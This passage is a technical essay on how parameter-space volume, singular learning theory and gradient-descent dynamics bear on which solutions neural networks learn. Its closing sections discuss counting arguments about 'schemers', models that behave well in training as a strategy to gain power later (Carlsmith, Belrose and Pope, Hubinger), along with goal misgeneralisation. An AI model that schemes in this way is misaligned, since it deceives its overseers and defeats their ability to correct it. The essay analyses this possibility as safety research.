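with high probability, leaving out logarithms and the dimensions of the input and output. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 5 and d = 3, the numerator is 150,000, while the large network has more than nine million weights. The bound is small because the larger network can contain the smaller one in many ways, with considerable freedom in the weights it does not need.

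The theorem also covers wrong labels, but the bound is weaker. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound for a suitably deep network is about Wε, again ignoring logarithms. With W = 1,000, the bound is useless once one label in a thousand is wrong. More importantly, the theorem is about random sampling, not SGD, and a randomly sampled network may generalise well even if SGD selects networks differently.

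Fan and colleagues offer indirect evidence that volume affects which solutions training reaches. Networks trained on a full dataset also fit any small part of it, so good solutions exist even when there are few examples. But training on 1% of the data never reached them. Fan and colleagues suggest that the poorer solutions have much more volume. This is plausible, but the gradients from so little data may also contain nothing that would lead SGD towards the better solutions.

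### What gradient flow leaves unchanged

The two-weight network f(x) = abx is simple enough to show how training departs from sampling by volume. Start with gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the full training set with infinitely small steps. Let B = ab, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to B. Then

da/dt = -gb and db/dt = -ga

d(a² - b²)/dt = 2a(-gb) - 2b(-ga) = 0

The imbalance a² - b² therefore keeps its starting value. Suppose the data require a slope of 1 and training starts at (1.25, 0.25), where the imbalance is 1.5. Gradient flow ends at (1.41, 0.71), the only configuration with positive weights whose product is 1 and whose imbalance is still 1.5. Gradient flow crosses the orbits at right angles, so it never moves along one.

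Here the position on the orbit makes no difference to the function. It can make a difference if the data leave several functions open. Take a network with two inputs,

f(x_1, x_2) = a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2

and a single training example with inputs 2 and 1 and output 2. Any slopes B_1 = a_1b_1 and B_2 = a_2b_2 with 2B_1 + B_2 = 2 fit it exactly.

| Starting weights | Imbalance of each pair | Slopes after training | Output for inputs 0 and 1 |
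|---|---|---|---|
| a_1 = a_2 = b_1 = b_2 = 0.01 | 0 | 0.995 and 0.010 | 0.010 |
| a_1 = a_2 = 10, b_1 = b_2 = 0 | 100 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each slope changes at a rate proportional to its input times (a² + b²). In the balanced network, a² + b² is twice the slope, so each slope grows exponentially. The first slope has the larger input and grows to nearly 1 before the second is noticeable. In the unbalanced network, a² + b² stays close to 100 for both pairs, so the slopes grow in the ratio of the inputs, 2 to 1.

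Both networks initially output almost exactly zero, and under any fixed measure a given function has the same volume for both networks. Volume can therefore predict at most how often each function appears over many random starts, not which function a particular start will lead to.

### Finite steps, noise and weight decay

Real training takes steps of some finite size η. One step changes a to a - ηgb and b to b - ηga, so the new imbalance is

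(a - ηgb)² - (b - ηga)² = (1 - η²g²)(a² - b²)

Unless the steps are very large, each one shrinks the imbalance slightly. With the full training set, g approaches zero as the fit improves, and the shrinking stops. With random batches and noisy labels, g keeps fluctuating even around the best fit. Suppose η is 0.1 and g is 0.5 or -0.5 at every step. The imbalance then shrinks by 0.25% per step, leaving 8% of it after 1,000 steps. The network that gradient flow left at (1.41, 0.71) would drift along the orbit to about (1.03, 0.97).

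If the labels are exact, g is zero for every batch once ab = 1, and the drift stops. This fits a result in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which models SGD in linear networks with balanced weights and calculates the distribution it eventually settles into. This distribution is the same as for gradient flow when there is no label noise, and close to a Boltzmann distribution when there is. Something like thermal equilibrium can therefore arise only if the noise persists.

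*Stochastic learning flow* (2026) gives equations for the average path of SGD that include step size. In a linear network with two units per layer, the equations closely matched the extra pull on the weights in many actual runs, over a range of step sizes and batch sizes.

Large steps also exclude some configurations. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum where the curvature exceeds 2/η. For the loss (ab - 1)², the largest curvature at a minimum is 2(a² + b²), so with η = 0.1 the sum a² + b² must be less than 10. This rules out (10, 0.1) but leaves (1, 1) stable. Instability can therefore push training towards flatter minima. *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* (2025) found that generalisation improved only when the steps were large enough to make training unstable. The benefit of large early steps lasted after the step size fell.

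Weight decay balances the weights whatever the data are. It adds -γa to da/dt and -γb to db/dt, where γ is its strength, so

d(a² - b²)/dt = -2γ(a² - b²)

With γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the imbalance falls by a factor of ten in about 1,150 steps. Weight decay also changes the function slightly. For the same loss, the final slope is 1 - γ/2, or 0.995.

Training and sampling favour different configurations along a single orbit. If we draw a and b from standard Gaussians and keep only pairs with ab = 1, the typical (root-mean-square) imbalance is 2.4. Gradient flow started from the same Gaussians gives 2, and persistent label noise drives the imbalance towards zero. A flat measure has no typical imbalance, because it spreads the configurations over the orbit's infinite length. All of these configurations compute y = x, but in the network with two inputs, a change in balance during training can change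 which function the network learns.

### An open problem from 2026

Singular learning theory predicts that, among solutions with the same loss, a Bayesian posterior puts increasing weight on those with the lowest learning coefficient, λ. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that whether the theory's geometry also predicts what gradient descent selects is a central open question.

Even if training does select behaviours in proportion to their volume, the learning coefficient λ could predict only choices between solutions with different values of λ. In the network with two inputs, λ is 1/2 for every exact fit to the single training example, yet gradient flow reaches different fits from different starting points.

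Researchers already apply the theory to networks trained by SGD, by sampling configurations near the trained weights. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction made this way. They trained a 15-million-parameter network to generate patterns of occupied squares that contain a connected path from the bottom to the top of a 16 × 16 grid. Local sampling suggested that sparser patterns would make the connected path easier to learn, and the network did learn faster when they retrained it on more of the sparse patterns. This supports local sampling as a way to study training, but it does not show that SGD is biased towards solutions with a low λ.

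Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks, where we can calculate both sides of the comparison. If f(x) = abx starts with equal weights and has to learn a slope s, its slope B follows

dB/dt = 2B(s - B)

in suitable units of time. A larger linear network, suitably initialised, has one such equation for each independent component of its task. If each component starts at 0.0001, one with strength 2 is half learned at time 2.5 and one with strength 1 at time 4.6. The loss therefore falls like a staircase. On each flat stretch, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill.

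Each stage adds a component to what the network computes. In the attention head discussed earlier, λ was higher for targets with more components, so λ might rise in steps as the loss falls in steps. But the usual definition of λ does not work at a saddle. Some directions there lead downhill, so the volume of nearby configurations with a loss at most ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero with ε. Levine suggests using only the configurations whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. The problem is to find the right definition, calculate λ at each saddle, and prove or disprove that it rises at every stage.

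A proof would show that gradient flow and Bayesian learning both move from crude solutions to more complex ones in these networks, but not that λ determines the choice between solutions that fit equally well. We need a task with at least two such solutions to show that.

In another of Levine's problems, a network learns to play a one-dimensional game in which a coin is nearly always at the right-hand end. The policies "move right" and "go to the coin" both fit nearly all the training data, but they differ when the coin is elsewhere. Levine asks for the probability, over random starts, that the trained network moves right when the two policies disagree. The answer should depend on the network's width, the way the game is encoded as input, and the fraction of training games with a randomly placed coin. The encoding decides the outcome for linear policies, but the problem is open for networks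 of finite width, even with two hidden neurons and no randomly placed coins.

With a formula for this probability, we could check whether gradient descent tends to find the policy with the lower λ or, when λ is equal, the one with more volume. Agreement across many widths and encodings would be strong evidence that the theory applies to training. If gradient descent reliably found the policy with the higher λ and the smaller volume, the preference the theory predicts would not carry over to gradient descent in general.

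## What can the count say about a network's internal workings?

Two networks can behave identically but use different mechanisms, meaning different internal steps of computation. Training data are evidence about behaviour, so if two mechanisms give the same output on every input, no data can favour one over the other. In a Bayesian calculation, only a difference in their volumes can then make one more probable than the other. Researchers have used this idea to predict which internal structures networks will have, and arguments that AI systems will have dangerous goals use a similar count.

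### One behaviour, two mechanisms

The earlier network with two ReLU neurons has 11 configurations that compute 2 ReLU(x). In ten of them, one neuron does all the work and the other is silent. In the eleventh, each neuron contributes ReLU(x). Any dataset has the same probability under all 11. If the configurations have equal priors, the odds are therefore ten to one in favour of a single working neuron, both before any data arrive and after a million examples. For any mechanisms A and B with the same behaviour,

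P(A|D) / P(B|D) = V_A / V_B

where V_A and V_B are their volumes under the prior.

With continuous weights, this ratio can depend on the amount of data. Configurations close to A compute only approximately the same function, and more data rule out more of them. With n examples, the relevant volume is the one within a tolerance of about 1/n, so the odds shift if one volume shrinks faster than the other as n grows. For a single symbol, the earlier program that reads it three times and goes with the majority has about 6 times the volume of a program that reads it once at a squared error of 10^-4, and 58 times at 10^-8. More data therefore strengthen the preference for the majority vote, even though the two programs give identical outputs when they run without errors.

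### Equal loss and different answers elsewhere

Mechanisms can also produce the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on other inputs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the example of an agent that should learn to go to a piece of cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the corner during training, going to the corner earns almost as much reward. If it is always there, both goals earn the same reward, and we can distinguish them only by testing the agent with the cheese elsewhere.

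Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the free energy formula to compare such solutions. When two solutions have the same training loss and the same multiplicity, the odds in favour of the first are approximately

K × n^(λ_2 - λ_1)

where K contains everything that does not depend on n. Suppose the learning coefficients are 10 and 12 and there are 1,000,000 examples. The odds are then 10^12 × K. The first solution is "simpler" in the sense that Levine gives the word in singular learning theory, a smaller learning coefficient and not fewer parameters.

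Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the lower-order terms cancel, which amounts to setting K to 1. But K could easily be smaller than 10^-12, which would reverse the preference. For example, this could happen if the first solution uses 15 identical neurons and the second uses 15 different ones, because the second then has 15!, or about 1.3 × 10^12, relabelled copies for each copy of the first.

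The prior can have the same effect. Under independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation 1, increasing a configuration's sum of squared weights by 55 lowers its density by a factor of about 10^12. For a million weights drawn from that prior, the sum is about a million with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so a difference of 55 is tiny.

Enough data will eventually overcome any fixed K. If K is 10^-15, the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the first solution with a million examples and 1,000 to 1 in its favour with a billion. But to know which side of the crossover we are on, we have to measure the volumes themselves, because the two learning coefficients are not enough.

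### Structures that leave weights free

Each direction in weight space that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged can lower the learning coefficient by 1/2, so internal structures that create such directions should be more probable, other things being equal. To look for these structures, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between an altered network's outputs and those of the original. This loss is zero only if the two networks give the same output on every training input, whereas networks with the same training loss can make different mistakes. They also measure the learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance, since trained networks contain noise and few of their symmetries are exact.

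The simplest structure is a redundant neuron. Suppose that, on all the training data, a third neuron's output equals the sum of the first two. For any neuron in the next layer, we can add a number t to its weights from the first two and subtract t from its weight from the third without changing its total input. If the next layer has 100 neurons, this gives 100 free directions. Similarly, if the later layers ignore some combination of a layer's inputs, the weights that feed this combination are free, at least for small changes.

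The third structure Bushnaq and colleagues describe is a group of ReLU neurons that switch on and off for the same training inputs. They behave like part of a linear layer, so we can mix them with a matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer. A group of k such neurons can have k² free directions, whereas k neurons with different firing patterns have only k, one for rescaling each neuron.

You can't tell from the learning coefficient alone which structure a network has. A redundant neuron that feeds 90 others lowers it by 45. Ten synchronised neurons also lower it by 45 compared with ten unsynchronised ones, because they have 100 free directions instead of 10. A weight that is free on the training data may still affect the output for new inputs, unless something like weight decay has pushed it to zero.

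Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that modular networks, whose parts hardly interact, tend to have lower learning coefficients. If two modules are separate, using the freedom in one never removes freedom in the other, so their free directions add up. Connections between modules can remove some of this freedom. In a rough calculation, the amount removed depends on the logarithm of the connection's weight. At a tolerance of 10^-4, a weight of 0.1 removes half as much freedom as a weight of 1, and a weight of 0.01 or less removes none.

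Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is heuristic. It holds the weights between the modules fixed, and varying them could give non-modular networks extra freedom. There might also be so many more non-modular solutions that they have more volume in total.

### The volume of compositional solutions

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, try to compare the totals. A compositional solution splits a task into simple parts that the network can reuse, and each neuron depends on only a few others. Other solutions spread each part over many neurons. For a task with P parts and a network with L hidden layers of W neurons, their proof limits the compositional share of the low-loss volume to at most

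W! / ((W - P)! × W^(PL))

W!/(W - P)! is the number of ways to assign the P parts to different neurons in a first layer of W neurons. W^(PL) is the paper's estimate of the number of ways to place the parts, with redundant copies, across all L layers. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper limit on the share of low-loss volume that belongs to compositional solutions. For three parts and two layers, the limit is 0.26% when each layer has 6 neurons and 0.0004% when each has 60. On this calculation, almost all the low-loss volume in a wide network belongs to solutions that are not compositional.

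The proof assumes that each of these W^(PL) arrangements has at least as much volume as a compositional solution, and that the arrangements do not overlap. The first assumption is doubtful if compositional solutions are more degenerate, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest. Do and colleagues' own experiments also cast doubt on it, since the compositional minima they found were flatter than the others. Do and colleagues also use a uniform measure over the weights and limit only the weights of inactive neurons. Rescaling the active ReLU neurons makes the volume under this measure infinite unless their weights are limited too.

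The paper also claims that the compositional share approaches 1 in the smallest network that can do the task, so training will almost always find a compositional solution. But an upper limit can't show that a share is large, and for three parts the limit in that network is the 0.26% above. In a test with three parts, Do and colleagues trained ten networks of each size. The fraction that became compositional was highest at the predicted width of 6, which is useful evidence about what training finds but doesn't measure volume.

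The two arguments could both be right. A modular solution might have more volume than any single tangled one, while the tangled solutions have more volume in total. Or the tangled solutions could be like the small basins of the highly compressed soft spheres, which vastly outnumbered the large ones but filled almost none of the space.

### Counting arguments about goals

Whether a capable AI system would behave well only during training also depends partly on its internal mechanisms. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the possibility of a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that they outnumber the non-schemers that get high reward. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training and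 gaining power afterwards would help it achieve most such goals. On this argument, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser, "hazy" version of the counting argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model would be a schemer, if it pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods on varied long tasks.

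Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same counting argument would predict that neural networks always overfit. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples, and practically all of them give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. Yet trained networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope attribute this false prediction to the principle of indifference, which they reject for goals as well as for functions. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

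Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that this count fails because it runs over functions, when it should run over parameters or algorithms. Suppose a program has 100 bits. A general rule takes up 20 of them and the other 80 have no effect, so 2^80 programs implement the rule. A program that memorises the training examples needs 60 bits to store them and uses the other 40 to set its answers on other inputs, so there are 2^40 such programs, each computing a different function. The memorising functions outnumber the general rule by 2^40 to 1, but the programs that implement the rule outnumber those that memorise by the same ratio.

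Hubinger's point preserves the form of the counting argument, but it doesn't establish that schemers have more volume. Hubinger conceded that we don't understand the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do the count there. Belrose answered that the correct calculation uses the distribution of the starting weights, so it no longer depends on indifference and shouldn't be called a counting argument. The two are close on the mathematics, since both reject counting functions. They disagree about whether we can use reasoning about programs to learn anything about neural networks, whose size and structure are fixed before training.

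We can extend the example to goals. Suppose an honest model needs k bits to specify the right goal, while a schemer can leave those bits to chance but needs m extra bits to plan its deception. The number of possible goals affects k but not m. The odds in favour of schemers are 2^(k - m), so they are about a million to one in favour if k is 30 and m is 10, and about a million to one against if k is 10 and m is 30.

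Much of the later discussion is in effect about m. Belrose and Pope argue that m is large, because a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues, and networks favour functions that change slowly with their inputs. In the comments on their essay, one defender of the counting argument holds that a powerful AI would already be able to plan and deceive, so a schemer wouldn't need to develop these abilities separately. Another commenter asks what the counting still adds once we weight goals by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

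The same commenter points to an agent that learned to move right instead of collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, although many strange strategies would also have fitted the new levels. This is good evidence against the idea that wrong goals are likely merely because there are many of them. It is weaker evidence about schemers, because a successful schemer would also collect the coin in the new levels.

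*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of these arguments. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For a neural network, "many more" has to mean more volume under the distribution we draw from, and training on data may itself be the strong reason to expect a Y.

### What would have to be measured

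A volume in parameter space could support only the version of the scheming argument that counts parameter settings. The argument assumes that schemers and honest models have the same training loss, so the Bayesian odds would be the ratio of their total volumes under the distribution of initial parameters. The version that counts functions uses the wrong weighting, and the hazy version does not specify one.

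Measuring the ratio requires a way to tell which configurations are schemers. This is difficult even in principle if, as Belrose and Pope argue, a goal is only a convenient description of behaviour and not a component of the network. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for several plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Avoiding lawsuits is an explicit objective inside the system, but the plans it produces depend just as much on what the language model suggests. Defining schemers by their behaviour avoids this problem, but the definition has to cover situations that never occur in training.

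With simple goals, researchers can already measure part of what they need. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was at a random position in 60% of training episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The agents typically went through three stages, and the team estimated the learning coefficient in each for 25 agents:

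| What the agent does | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Goes to the cheese wherever it is | 329 |

They use a version of the free energy formula in which regret, the shortfall from the best possible average reward, replaces the loss. The formula covers tasks where no sequence of moves can beat the optimal return from its starting point. A simpler policy with higher regret can then be more probable until the number of episodes n satisfies

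n / ln n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

If going to the corner lowered the average reward by 0.01, the difference of 203 between the last two stages would keep that behavior favored for about 250,000 episodes, ignoring the constant. But this number depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward would double the regret and leave λ unchanged, so the switch would come at about 120,000 episodes. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the probability of the data fixes the scale, but here the team has to choose it.

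These estimates also don't apply to training in which the cheese is always in the corner. The learning coefficient depends on the data, and any weights that matter only when the cheese is elsewhere could then change without affecting the training loss. To compare two goals that fit the training data equally well, we would need to measure both learning coefficients on those data, along with the constants. Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior could delay or remove a switch between policies.

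Researchers could train some models to scheme and others to be honest, match their training losses, and compare their local volumes, much as Scherlis and Belrose compared poisoned and ordinary image classifiers. The result would cover only the regions around those models, whereas the counting argument is about the combined volume of schemers with every possible goal. The argument is also about training, which may not select models by volume.
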